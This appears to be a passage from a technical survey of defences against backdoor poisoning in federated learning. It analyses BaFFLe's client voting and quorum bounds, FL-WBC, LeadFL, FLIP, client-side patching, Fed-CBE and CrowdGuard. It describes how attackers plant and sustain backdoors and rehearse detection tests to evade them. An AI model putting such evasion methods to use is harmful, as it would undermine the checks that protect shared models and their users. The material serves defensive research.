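A score slightly above a recent average is weak evidence, so a single tester raises many false alarms. When the server ran the same test alone on CIFAR-10, with windows of 10 and 20, it flagged 11–19% of clean models. Client voting reduced this to 0.7–2.9%. If ten clients each raised false alarms independently at the server's rate, at least five would object to the same clean model in 0.3–2.8% of rounds.

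### What the server gets to see

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because clients vote only on the combined result. Möllering's thesis describes how to join the two protocols. A client that objects stays out of the next secure aggregation, which treats it as a device that has dropped out.

The drawback is that the server learns that a round was poisoned but not by whom, so it must discard the honest clients' work too and cannot exclude the attacker. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and attack whenever the server picks them. A random draw of ten clients contains at least one attacker about two thirds of the time, and a perfect detector would discard all those rounds. Zhao and colleagues' scheme would discard only the affected groups. Andreina and colleagues explicitly aim only to detect successful injections so that honest participants can react.

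### How many objections should it take?

The quorum has to allow for honest mistakes as well as malicious votes, because a client with few cars in its data cannot reliably judge errors on cars. The paper uses $\rho$ in one place for the honest voters who err and in another for those who judge correctly. This report instead uses $w$ for the share of honest voters who err, and $m$ for the number of malicious voters among the $n$ voters.

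A clean model can draw objections from all $m$ malicious voters and from the $w(n-m)$ honest ones who are mistaken, so the quorum must be higher than their sum. A poisoned model draws objections only from the $(1-w)(n-m)$ honest voters who judge correctly, so the quorum can't be higher than that:

$$m + w(n-m) \;<\; q \;\le\; (1-w)(n-m).$$

If two of ten voters are attackers and $w=0.2$, then 1.6 of the eight honest voters err on average. The quorum must exceed 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 and be at most 8 − 1.6 = 6.4, so a quorum of 4, 5 or 6 works.

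The two limits always add up to $n$, so half the votes lies exactly midway between them. With an even number of voters, $q=n/2$ therefore works whenever any quorum does, and the server can choose it without estimating $m$ or $w$. What it can't avoid is the condition that some quorum must exist, which requires

$$m < \frac{(1-2w)\,n}{2(1-w)} .$$

With $w=0.2$ and ten voters, this gives 3.75, so the defence tolerates three attackers but not four, even though four is still a minority. Andreina and colleagues argue more generally that a simple honest majority is not enough for any defence that pools clients' opinions on non-IID data. Some later schemes still rely on one. In *FIDELIS* (2025), a blockchain-based defence, all clients vote on every update, and an update needs more than 50% of the votes. The only stated justification is that malicious clients are not a majority.

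Honest voters can err much more often than one time in five. *PoCQ* (2026) tested two older validation schemes, VBFL and LBFL, and found that they excluded between a tenth and four fifths of honest contributions. In VBFL, a validator retrains a candidate update on its own data and then measures the change in accuracy. When the data was IID, one pass of retraining repaired updates that attackers had filled with random noise. This left no loss of accuracy to detect, and the attackers' updates scored below the honest ones on that measure. These schemes judge individual updates in networks without a central server, and the attacks were not backdoors, so the rates do not apply to BaFFLe. The results do show that $w$ depends on what the voters measure and on the data they hold.

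### Results on two datasets

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST. In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. The class mixes came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9, a fairly mild skew. The main experiment started with a model that had trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. It trained for 20 more clean rounds to build a history, and then a single client made three model-replacement attacks over the next 20 rounds.

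On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, and no validating client held such images. On FEMNIST, the attacker relabelled an entire class, which is much easier to notice. The experiments used three splits of each dataset, varying the share held by the server. The ranges below cover those splits, with only clients voting and a quorum of 5.

| Look-back window | CIFAR-10: clean models rejected | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean models rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed |
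|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a window of 20, letting the server vote as well kept the misses at zero and raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to at most 4.3%. The clients' contribution is clearest in the false positives. On FEMNIST, with the same window, the server alone rejected 17.9% of clean models when it held 0.1% of the data and none when it held 1%, while the clients rejected none in either case.

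Each zero is based on at most 15 attacks, three in each of five runs. A defence that missed 18% of attacks would still catch all 15 about one time in twenty. The agreement across three splits makes such luck less likely, but a miss rate of a few per cent would not show up, and that may be enough for an attacker who can try again every few rounds.

The quorum affected the results less than the window did. On CIFAR-10, misses fell to almost zero once the quorum was 7 or lower, and false positives rose slightly at the lowest values. The researchers recommend a quorum of 5 to 7. On FEMNIST, every quorum from 3 to 9 gave perfect results because every validating client noticed the attack, so these results reflect how easy the attack was to detect more than the choice of quorum. None of the experiments had a group of malicious clients cast false votes, so the recommended range applies to voters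 who are honest but sometimes wrong.

In a further experiment, training started from scratch and BaFFLe was switched on after about 500 rounds. The attacker poisoned rounds 100 and 300, and attacked repeatedly from round 530. BaFFLe missed one of the later attacks, on FEMNIST. The experiment was meant to test BaFFLe when the early models are not trustworthy. But the last early attack came some 200 rounds before the defence began, so a window of 20 models would have contained none of the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, the early backdoors also faded almost at once. An attack shortly before the defence began would have been a harder test, because it would have put a backdoored model into the reference history.

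### An attacker who rehearses

An adaptive attacker can run the clients' test before sending its update. Andreina and colleagues gave their attacker the values of $\ell$ and $q$ and let it adjust the poisoned model until, on its own data, only the backdoor images were misclassified and the changes in error stayed below the rejection threshold. It could not run the test on the other clients' data, so a model that looked normal on the attacker's own car images might still make unusual mistakes on theirs.

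On CIFAR-10, clients voting alone missed 11.1% of these attacks in one data split and none in the other two. The server alone missed a third of them in two splits, and clients and server together missed none. All the rates are multiples of one ninth, so each probably comes from nine attacks, and 11.1% is a single miss. The clients also missed 11.1% of ordinary attacks in another split. These numbers are too small to show whether rehearsing helped the attacker against the clients, though it seems to have helped against the server.

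It is reasonable to assume that the attacker does not know other clients' data when that data consists of private photographs or messages. The assumption is weaker when a public dataset resembles the clients' data, or when the attacker controls many clients and can pool their data. The experiments include neither case. The more the clients' data differs, the less accurately an attacker can predict the vote by testing a model on its own data, but the more often honest voters misjudge a model.

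The adaptive test also gave an estimate of how often honest voters fail. At least five of the ten validating clients recognised most of the adaptive attacks, and the researchers took five wrong votes as the worst case, or $w=0.5$. Under the quorum limits above, that leaves no room for even one attacker. The paper nevertheless gives a limit of 3.33 attackers in ten, because at this point it uses a looser condition, that the honest voters who judge correctly outnumber the attackers:

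$$(1-w)(n-m) > m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m < \frac{(1-w)\,n}{2-w} .$$

The two bounds disagree because honest voters can make two different mistakes. Let $a$ be the share who object to a clean model and $b$ the share who fail to object to a poisoned one. The quorum then has to satisfy

$$m + a(n-m) < q \le (1-b)(n-m).$$

Setting $a=b=w$ gives the strict version. Setting $a=0$ and $b=0.5$ gives the paper's 3.33, so the looser bound holds if honest voters sometimes miss attacks but never raise false alarms. But they do raise some, and if $a$ is 0.15, in the middle of the range for the server's own test on CIFAR-10, the limit drops to about 2.6 attackers. With two attackers, the only quorum that works is then 4. The recommended values of 5 to 7 would all fail, because only four of the eight honest voters would object to the poisoned model. Half the votes would also no longer be a safe default,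 because it is the midpoint of the workable range only when both mistakes are equally common.

These limits apply per round, so an unlucky draw of voters can exceed them.

### The cost of sending a history

Validating clients are selected at random and may not have seen the global model for a long time, so the server has to send them its recent history along with the new model. With models of about 10 MB and a window of 20, this comes to about 200 MB per selected client per round. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to about 20 MB.

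A client that participates frequently only has to download the global models it has missed. In the CIFAR-10 setup, where the server picks each client about twice in 20 rounds, the reported compressed total is at most 40 MB over that period. In a system with 3,550 clients, where the server picks ten per round, each client participates about once in 355 rounds and would have to download the whole window of recent models each time. The download size also grows in proportion to the size of the model, which makes the method harder to use for models much larger than the image classifiers in these tests.

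The same clients can validate and train, which avoids an extra exchange of messages. Each selected client checks the model from the previous round. If it approves, it immediately trains on that model and returns its vote with its update. If the model loses the overall vote, the training done by the clients that approved it is wasted.

### BaFFLe and the three tests

BaFFLe depends heavily on its clients but is much less independent of tuning, mainly because of its look-back window. The errors at window lengths of 10 and 30 go in opposite directions on the two datasets, so no rule such as "longer is safer" would have led to 20. The researchers suggest that on CIFAR-10 a longer window includes more small outliers, which make a new outlier look less exceptional. On FEMNIST, a window of 10 was apparently too short. The threshold at that length is an average of just two scores, and BaFFLe rejected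 no models, clean or poisoned.

The choice of test also matters. In Möllering's thesis, which used standard deviations instead of LOF, a window of 10 worked best on CIFAR-10 among values from 10 to 1,000. A server operator with a new dataset could simulate attacks and see which window catches them, but would then be tuning to the attacks they had thought of. BaFFLe's threshold rule adapts to each client's data but still contains two fixed fractions, a half and a quarter, which the experiments did not vary separately from the window.

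BaFFLe's users must also choose when to switch it on. In the first few hundred rounds, honest updates change the per-class errors so much that BaFFLe would reject many of them and slow training. *CrowdGuard* (2022), which proposes a later defence, criticises BaFFLe for needing this clean warm-up period and empirically chosen thresholds. It also reports a comparison in which backdoor accuracy was 80% with BaFFLe in place.

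BaFFLe depends less on knowing the number of attackers in advance than Krum or the robust learning rate does. The paper derives the quorum from an estimate of $m$, but a quorum of half the votes needs no such estimate as long as honest voters make their two kinds of mistake about equally often and wrong votes of every kind total less than half. This requires an honest majority with a margin for error. The size of the margin depends on the data, and the server cannot measure it without knowing which models are poisoned.

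The experiments do not settle the third test, because all of them used a learning rate of 0.1 and two local epochs. Larger local steps would make the per-class errors fluctuate more between clean rounds. LOF would partly compensate, because it compares each change with recent ones, but the added noise would still make a backdoor's side effects harder to detect.

Andreina and colleagues designed the test for semantic backdoors, whose trigger images resemble ordinary members of a class, and they expect other types to need other tests. A backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels that never occurs in the clients' data may barely change the errors on clean images, in which case a vote based only on those errors would not detect it.

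## Clients change their own training to resist backdoors, 2021–2026

Honest clients can change their local training so that their updates counteract any backdoor already in the global model, without having to detect it. Unlike in BaFFLe, clients do not vote on the global model, so malicious clients have no vote to misuse. The server averages updates as usual, so secure aggregation still works. However, the server cannot check whether a client has done the extra work.

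In FL-WBC, LeadFL and Fed-CBE, clients disturb parts of the model where a backdoor could survive, without knowing what the backdoor is. In FLIP and client-side patching, clients try to reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to ignore it.

### Why honest training can leave a backdoor intact

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), a different group from the Sun and colleagues who tested norm clipping, asked in *FL-WBC* why an attack's effect outlasts the attack. They defined the effect $\delta$ as the difference between the weights the model would have had without the attack and the weights it has.

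An honest client that starts from the poisoned model computes a slightly different gradient from the one it would have computed on the clean model. The difference is approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the gradient for weight $j$ changes as weight $k$ changes. A training step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate $\eta$, so it turns the effect into

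$$\delta - \eta H\delta = (I-\eta H)\,\delta ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $H\delta$ is zero, the client trains exactly as it would have on the clean model, and nothing pulls the weights back. The directions for which this is true make up the kernel of $H$.

Over a round, the factors from each client's steps multiply, and the server averages the products. With $K$ clients that count equally,

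$$\delta_t \approx \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i}\left(I-\eta H_{k,i}\right)\right]\delta_{t-1}.$$

For a single weight, the Hessian is one number, the curvature of the loss. A client with 600 images and a batch size of 32 takes 19 steps in one pass over its data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 5, each step leaves 95% of the attack's effect on the weight, so 38% remains after the full pass. With zero curvature, all of the effect remains, however long honest training continues.

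Sun, Li and colleagues measured $H\delta$ for ten attacks in one run on Fashion-MNIST. It was 3.56 for the earliest attack, which faded quickly, and between 0 and 0.07 for the other nine. They conclude that effective attacks lie in or near the kernel of $H$. Non-IID data makes this worse, because a client with only a few classes trains only some of the weights. The same effect could also explain why rare-word embeddings preserved Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors.

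The server cannot calculate these Hessians without the clients' data, so Sun, Li and colleagues put the defence on the clients.

### FL-WBC adds noise where the gradient barely changes

Even a small digit classifier with 165,000 weights has a Hessian with 27 billion entries, so FL-WBC uses a cheap substitute. After each training step, the client compares every weight's gradient with its gradient one step earlier. A small change suggests low curvature. The client then draws a random number $\Upsilon_j$ for each weight $j$ from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and applies

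$$W_j \leftarrow W_j + \eta\,\Upsilon_j \quad\text{if}\quad \left|g_j^{\text{now}} - g_j^{\text{before}}\right| \le |\Upsilon_j| .$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the random draw is 0.3. A weight whose gradient changed by 0.05 receives noise of 0.003, and one whose gradient changed by 0.6 receives none. The noise therefore falls mostly on weights that honest training barely changes. The change in gradient is a rough substitute, because it can also result from different images in the next batch.

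In the experiments, the attackers chose one or ten images and trained the model to mislabel them, without using triggers. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being an attack round, in which five of the ten clients were malicious. The main measure was how many rounds passed before the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%.

With one image and $s=0.4$, FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within five rounds on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two server rules, which take the median or a trimmed mean of each weight across clients, had not removed it after ten. Sun, Li and colleagues also compared FL-WBC with differential-privacy methods, which add noise to every weight, allowing each method to lose up to 5% accuracy. On IID data, FL-WBC needed one round and the privacy methods needed more than five. On non-IID data, FL-WBC needed up to five rounds and the privacy methods needed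 more than ten.

With ten images, FL-WBC removed the effect in one round, but accuracy fell by up to 3% on IID data and 10% on non-IID data. The abstract's phrase "nearly no accuracy drop" understates the non-IID loss.

The model also remains exposed during the five rounds it takes to recover. If one in ten rounds contains an attack, about 41% of rounds either contain one or follow one within four rounds.

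Sun, Li and colleagues argue that no attacker can adapt to FL-WBC, because the noise is random and depends on private data, but they did not test this experimentally. In a separate check of their theory, they gave the attacker a penalty that pushed its effect towards the kernel, which lowered the measured $H\delta$ from 3.56 to 1.06 for the earliest attack. The same penalty would be an obvious way to start testing the defence against an adaptive attacker.

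FL-WBC's strength also depends on ordinary training settings. The learning rate multiplies the noise, and the client adds none after its first step because it has no earlier gradient for comparison. A client that takes only one step per round would add no noise. The paper's proof that training still converges assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, which would also weaken the protection. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, unlike the loss of a typical neural network.

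### LeadFL uses a penalty instead of noise

Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023), in *LeadFL*, also target the persistence of an attack, but they add a regularisation term to each honest client's loss. This is a penalty that steers training towards models with a desired property. They describe its purpose as making the Hessian "nullified". Taken literally, a zero Hessian would be the worst outcome under the formula above, because $I-\eta H$ would equal $I$ and the attack's effect would never fade. The quantity that has to vanish is $I-\eta H$ itself, so the formula calls for a loss of the form

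$$\mathcal{L}(W) + \beta\,\lVert I-\eta H(W)\rVert ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single weight and a learning rate of 0.01, the penalty is zero at a curvature of 100, where one step removes the whole effect. Above a curvature of 200, each step would overshoot and enlarge the effect. The right amount of curvature therefore depends on the learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues addressed bursty attacks, in which the number of malicious clients varies sharply from round to round. A server rule that can handle the average number may fail in a round with many more, and the backdoor then survives into later rounds with few malicious clients. Their method, LeadFL, works alongside a server-side defence and is meant to remove what gets through.

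In tests, adding LeadFL frequently lowered backdoor accuracy from more than 75% to less than 10%, on both IID and non-IID data. It also always reduced main-task accuracy less than the other client-side defences tested. These results are for LeadFL combined with a server-side defence, so they do not show how well the penalty works alone.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, later used a similar penalty against attacks meant to damage the model's general accuracy. Clients penalise the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, so that small changes to the weights have little effect on predictions. They report accuracy gains of 0.15% to 9.83% when clients add this penalty to existing server rules, but these gains are not evidence of resistance to backdoors.

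### FLIP reconstructs likely triggers

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) has honest clients look for the backdoor trigger in each round. The method relies on the fact that, in a backdoored model, an unusually small change to an image is often enough to switch its label to the attacker's target.

1. The client receives the global model and chooses pairs of classes, a source and a target. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, which is too many to search every time. The client therefore begins with ten broader searches, one per target class, and uses them to estimate how large a trigger each pair would need. It stores these estimates for later rounds and concentrates on pairs that need large triggers, because Zhang and colleagues expect training to strengthen those most.
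2. For a chosen pair, the client searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn an image $x$ into $x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,p$. The search minimises the model's error in assigning $x'$ to the target class, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. For a pixel of brightness 0.2, a mask value of 0.9 and a pattern value of 1.0 give 0.92, so the trigger almost covers the pixel.
3. The client stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images and keeps their correct labels. It then trains on the stamped and clean images together, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. If it has more than five images of both classes, it does this in both directions. Otherwise it covers only the direction for which it has source images.
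4. The client sends its update, and the server averages as usual.

At inference, FLIP can also reject any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. Training on stamped images tends to lower the model's confidence in the attacker's label, even when the model still chooses that label.

### What FLIP's guarantee covers

The proofs concern a much simpler system, with a single-layer linear model, one honest client and one malicious client. Let $a_c$ be the change that FLIP causes in the model's score for class $c$ on some input, and let $y$ be the label used to calculate the loss. If $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss with FLIP and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss without it, then

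$$\min_c a_c - a_y \;\le\; \mathcal{L}'-\mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_c a_c - a_y .$$

For a triggered image, $y$ is the attacker's target label, and the defender wants this loss to rise. Suppose FLIP changes the target's score by −0.9 and the scores of two other classes by +0.3 and −0.1. The lower limit on the change in loss is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 and the upper limit is 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the loss cannot fall.

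By a second theorem, the lower limit, added up over all triggered images, is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one by no more than a certain amount at every pixel. The lower limit can also never be above zero, because the target is itself one of the classes. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the loss on triggered images does not fall, which is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' statement that backdoor accuracy must decrease. An honest client also cannot check this condition, because the permitted difference depends on the real trigger.

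FLIP performed better than its theorem guarantees in an experiment that matched the theory's assumptions, using a linear digit classifier with one benign client and one malicious client. It lowered backdoor accuracy from about 64% to 5% in both single-shot and continuous attacks, while main-task accuracy fell by two to four percentage points.

### FLIP's results on larger models

The main experiments used neural networks and 100 clients with non-IID data. Ten clients took part in each round, including four malicious ones during an attack. In the single-shot attack, each malicious client took part in one round. In the continuous attack, malicious clients took part in every round after the model had converged. The trigger was always a fixed patch. FLIP used its confidence threshold only against the continuous attack.

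| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLIP | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | MNIST digits | 80.1% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 96.1% |
| Single-shot | Fashion-MNIST | 96.7% | 3.2% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Single-shot | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Continuous | MNIST digits | 100% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
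| Continuous | Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Continuous | CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

The single-shot results are weak evidence for FLIP, because most server-side defences also stopped that attack. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine that Zhang and colleagues compared left lower backdoor accuracy than FLIP. The methods differed more clearly under the continuous attack, where most of the nine left backdoor accuracy above 60% on all three datasets.

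Krum was an exception to the paper's claim that all existing defences failed. On the digits, its backdoor accuracy (0.1%) was lower than FLIP's and its main-task accuracy (97.6%) was higher. The two were close on Fashion-MNIST. FLIP was clearly better on CIFAR-10, where Krum's main-task accuracy dropped to 40%. The paper reports two figures for FLIP's backdoor accuracy under the continuous CIFAR-10 attack, 22.9% in the main comparison and 17.3% in a later one with Multi-Krum.

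Much of the protection against continuous attacks came from using a threshold to reject uncertain predictions. Without the threshold, backdoor accuracy was 22% on the digits, 31% on Fashion-MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. But the threshold was not enough by itself. When clients trained normally, it left backdoor accuracy at 52%, 99% and 83% respectively.

This makes the threshold FLIP's most important constant. Zhang and colleagues set it by experiment, at 0.3 for the two simpler datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. On the digit dataset, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered backdoor accuracy by only one percentage point and main-task accuracy by almost eight. An operator can measure the loss in main-task accuracy on clean data, but would need to know the trigger to measure the drop in backdoor accuracy.

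### How close must the reconstruction be?

Zhang and colleagues replaced FLIP's reconstructed triggers with random shapes in a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10. Backdoor accuracy stayed at about 81%, as if there were no defence. When clients trained with the real trigger, it fell to 2.6%, compared with 7.8% for FLIP. Training on random shapes therefore doesn't make a model generally resistant to triggers, so the reconstructed trigger has to be close to the real one.

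A search for small masks may never find a semantic backdoor, because a trigger such as a striped wall behind a car is not a small patch at a fixed position. The paper covers only patch triggers and leaves several less regular kinds to future work.

In the FLIP paper's adaptive attack, malicious clients ran FLIP's own trigger search and added the resulting triggers to their poisoned data. An adaptive attacker would presumably look for triggers that the search misses instead. Backdoor accuracy stayed below 19% on all three datasets, but main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60%, eleven points lower than under the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues call the adaptive attack ineffective on CIFAR-10, although it might still serve an attacker who also wanted to damage the model.

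Attacks have since become harder to stop. In Dao and colleagues' 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger-optimising attack IBA achieved 100% backdoor accuracy against 12 of 13 server-side defences. FLIP might help against IBA, because it is designed to make every class harder to reach with a small change, but its published results are all against fixed patches.

### Client-side patching moves the repair to the end

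In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Molina-Coronado (2024) also has clients reconstruct triggers, but postpones the retraining. Throughout training, each honest client searches for sparse triggers that make the model classify images from a source class as a target class. To save time, it keeps only the most promising target for each source. After the last round, the client stamps these triggers on its clean images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the global model on both stamped and clean images. Molina-Coronado argues that waiting saves computation and prevents attackers from learning which triggers the clients have patched.

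The search minimises the error in assigning stamped images to the target class, the error on clean images and the size of the trigger. The error on clean images doesn't affect the search while the model is fixed, because it depends on neither the trigger nor the target. In practice, the client looks for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign stamped images to the target class.

The experiments covered MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, with 40% of clients malicious and 50 rounds of training. The attacks were model replacement, DBA and Neurotoxin, which places a backdoor in weights that honest updates rarely change. The baselines were five server-side defences, including FoolsGold and LFighter, which groups updates into two clusters and discards the denser one. LFighter stopped every attack on IID data but failed against most of them on non-IID data:

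| Attack, non-IID data | Digits: no defence | Digits: LFighter | Digits: patching | Fashion: no defence | Fashion: LFighter | Fashion: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 99.1% | 99.1% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.4% |
| DBA | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.2% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Neurotoxin | 83.6% | 0% | 0% | 56.4% | 68.5% | 0.4% |

All figures are backdoor accuracies. Patching lowered main-task accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points compared with no defence. The other four baselines each failed, at least partly, against two or more attacks on each dataset.

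On IID data, patching left backdoor accuracies between 0% and 3.9%. The two 0% results are weak evidence that patching works, because Neurotoxin reached only 10.2% and 1.6% in those cases with no defence. According to the paper's conclusion, backdoor accuracy stayed below 3%, but three of the paper's twelve results are higher.

Both datasets consist of small greyscale images, the kind on which FLIP also did best. FLIP had combined trigger search with adversarial training two years earlier, although Molina-Coronado describes the newer method as the first client-side defence against backdoors to use adversarial learning. The paper does not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether patching the model once at the end works better than hardening it in every round.

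### Fed-CBE resets layers

Trigger reconstruction fails if the search misses the trigger. *Fed-CBE*, by Li, Shen and colleagues, instead disturbs the model without searching for a trigger. It targets attackers who build up a backdoor over many rounds through updates that each look harmless.

Fed-CBE combines three steps. Clients reset some of the model's layers at regular intervals, alternating which ones they reset, to break up whatever has accumulated in them. They also train the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. For example, a model that gives a car image 80% for "car" and 15% for "bird" would learn to give each of the nine wrong classes about 2.2%. This is meant to remove any special link to an attacker's target class without the client having to know which class that is. Finally, clients restore lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, training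 the model to reproduce the outputs of their own earlier local models. *FedDefender* (2023), another client-side defence, also uses distillation.

Li and colleagues report near-zero backdoor accuracy in most settings, across three datasets and three model architectures, with no loss of main-task accuracy. Backdoor accuracy remained very low even when a large share of clients was malicious. The choice of teacher may be a weakness, because a client's earlier local models started from earlier global models. If the attacker had already poisoned those global models, distillation could bring back part of the backdoor that the reset removed.

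### Constants and computing cost

None of the five schemes requires clients to know the number of attackers, but all have constants to set. Some entries for LeadFL and Fed-CBE follow from how the methods work.

| Scheme | Constants | Extra work for each honest client |
|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | Noise level $s$ | Stores two earlier copies of the weights and draws noise at each step |
| LeadFL | Strength of the penalty | Estimates curvature during training |
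| FLIP | Mask penalty, search length, number of class pairs, stamped images per batch, confidence threshold | Searches for triggers and trains on about twice as many images |
| Client-side patching | Sparsity penalty, search length | Searches for triggers in every round and fine-tunes once |
| Fed-CBE | Reset schedule, strength of forgetting and of distillation | Retrains the reset layers and runs earlier models as teachers |

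FL-WBC comes closest to needing no tuning. Sun, Li and colleagues used $s=0.4$ on two datasets, with both IID and non-IID data, and it removed the single-image attack each time. They also tried values from 0.1 to 1 and found that faster recovery came with lower accuracy, so an operator still has to choose $s$.

FL-WBC also needs the least computation, provided the device has enough memory. FLIP needs much more, because its batches contain 64 stamped images in addition to the usual 64 and the client also has to run the searches. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Molina-Coronado reports running times, although Molina-Coronado calls patching lightweight. The amount of computation could determine whether a phone that trains only while charging takes part.

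### When only some honest clients apply the defence

In the main experiments on FL-WBC, FLIP and client-side patching, every honest client applied the defence. None of the three papers tested a setting where some honest clients train without it. This could easily happen in practice if some devices have old software or too little computing power.

The formula for a fading attack gives a rough estimate of how participation affects methods that work like LeadFL. Suppose one round of defended training leaves 20% of an attack's effect, ordinary training leaves all of it, and the server averages the two. If half the clients apply the defence, 60% of the effect remains after one round and about 20% after three. If one client in five applies it, 84% remains after one round, and reaching about 20% takes nine rounds.

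An attacker who acts every round benefits more from partial adoption, because the model never has time to recover. If each round of the attack adds one unit of effect, the total settles at 1.25 units when everyone applies the defence, 2.5 when half do and 6.25 when a fifth do. This assumes that the effect stays in one direction and the linear approximation holds.

FL-WBC should weaken more slowly as fewer clients use it. Clients draw their noise independently, so much of it cancels when their updates are averaged. On weights to which all defended clients add noise, the remaining noise grows with the square root of the number of those clients. Halving that number therefore leaves about 71% of the noise. How much this would slow the model's recovery is unknown.

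FLIP's published results provide some indirect evidence that it can tolerate a 60% adoption rate. In an attack round, six of the ten clients applied the defence and the other four attacked. Replacing some of those attackers with honest clients that train normally should not make the backdoor stronger. The results do not show whether FLIP would work at 20% adoption.

FLIP's protection also depends on which clients apply it. A client can only search for triggers that change the classes it holds. If an attacker targets pictures of trucks and the clients with truck pictures all train normally, the clients applying FLIP have no truck pictures from which to reconstruct the trigger. They could still find a trigger that works on every class.

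Molina-Coronado does not say whether the server averages the models that clients patch at the end of training or each client keeps its own. If clients keep their own, a client can protect itself by patching even if the others don't, but any client that doesn't patch keeps the backdoor.

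## Clients inspect one another's models in protected hardware, 2022–2026

When BaFFLe's clients vote down a global model, the server has to discard the whole round, and the vote doesn't show which client attacked. If clients tested each local model separately, the server could drop only the poisoned ones. However, a local model can reveal private data about the client that trained it, so a malicious client could use the test to spy on the others.

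Rieger, Krauß and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Würzburg proposed a way around this in *CrowdGuard*, a 2022 preprint that they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. In CrowdGuard, clients inspect local models inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. A program running in one, called an enclave, keeps its data in encrypted memory that the machine's owner cannot read. Remote attestation lets another machine verify exactly which code an enclave runs before sending it anything.

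### A round of CrowdGuard

1. Each client starts an enclave and loads its own data into it. The server also runs in an enclave, and the clients and the server verify each other's code.
2. Clients train as usual and send their encrypted local models to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave forwards every local model to every participating client's enclave.
4. Each client's enclave tests the models on that client's data and returns a ballot, which marks each model as benign or poisoned. A client's own model automatically counts as benign on its ballot.
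5. The server's enclave combines the ballots, removes the rejected models and averages the rest.

This setup substitutes for cryptographic secure aggregation because the people who run the server never see an individual update. Clients verify the server's code because dishonest operators could otherwise send them made-up models and learn about their data from the ballots.

The enclaves keep the models confidential but don't prevent a malicious client from casting a dishonest ballot. The client can't alter the verified code, but it can load misleading data. Rieger and colleagues assume that it can obtain any ballot it wants this way.

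### Comparing hidden layers

BaFFLe's clients look only at a model's final predictions, and a careful attacker leaves those unchanged on images without the trigger. A neural network computes its prediction through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. CrowdGuard relies on the assumption that a backdoor must change some of these hidden-layer outputs, even for images without the trigger.

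For each image and layer, the enclave measures how far a local model's output lies from the global model's output. It uses two measures, Euclidean distance and cosine distance (which depends only on direction), and analyses them separately. Let $d_m$ be this distance for model $m$, and $d_v$ the distance for the validating client's own model. The enclave calculates

$$r_m = \frac{d_m}{d_v}, \qquad z_m = \operatorname{sgn}(r_m-1)\,(r_m-1)^2 .$$

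Suppose that on one image, a layer of the client's own model has moved 2.0 from the global model, while the same layer has moved 2.2 in another honest model and 3.0 in a poisoned one. The ratios to the client's own movement are 1.1 and 1.5. Squaring the excess over 1 gives scores of 0.01 and 0.25, so a fivefold difference in excess movement becomes a 25-fold difference in score. A model that has moved only 1.0 gets a negative score, −0.25.

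The enclave then averages the scores over the images in each class. Rieger and colleagues call the result the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric. The CIFAR-10 network provides six layer outputs, so for each distance measure, a client with images from all ten classes has 60 numbers per model, and a client with only one class has six.

Principal component analysis reduces these numbers to one per model by finding the weighted combination that varies most between models. In the experiments, this first component captured more than 65% of the variation, and usually more than 80%.

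### Pruning until the tests pass

If most models are honest, the median value belongs to an honest model or lies near one. If all the models are honest, their values should spread about equally far on either side of the median. The enclave therefore compares the distances from the median of the models above it with those of the models below it. It uses three standard tests to compare the means, variances and whole distributions of these distances. Each test raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The enclave also checks for single outliers with a boxplot rule and a three-standard-deviation rule.

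If any test raises an alarm, the enclave sorts the models into two clusters and rejects the smaller one. It repeats the analysis on the remaining models until there are no more alarms or it has rejected about half of the models.

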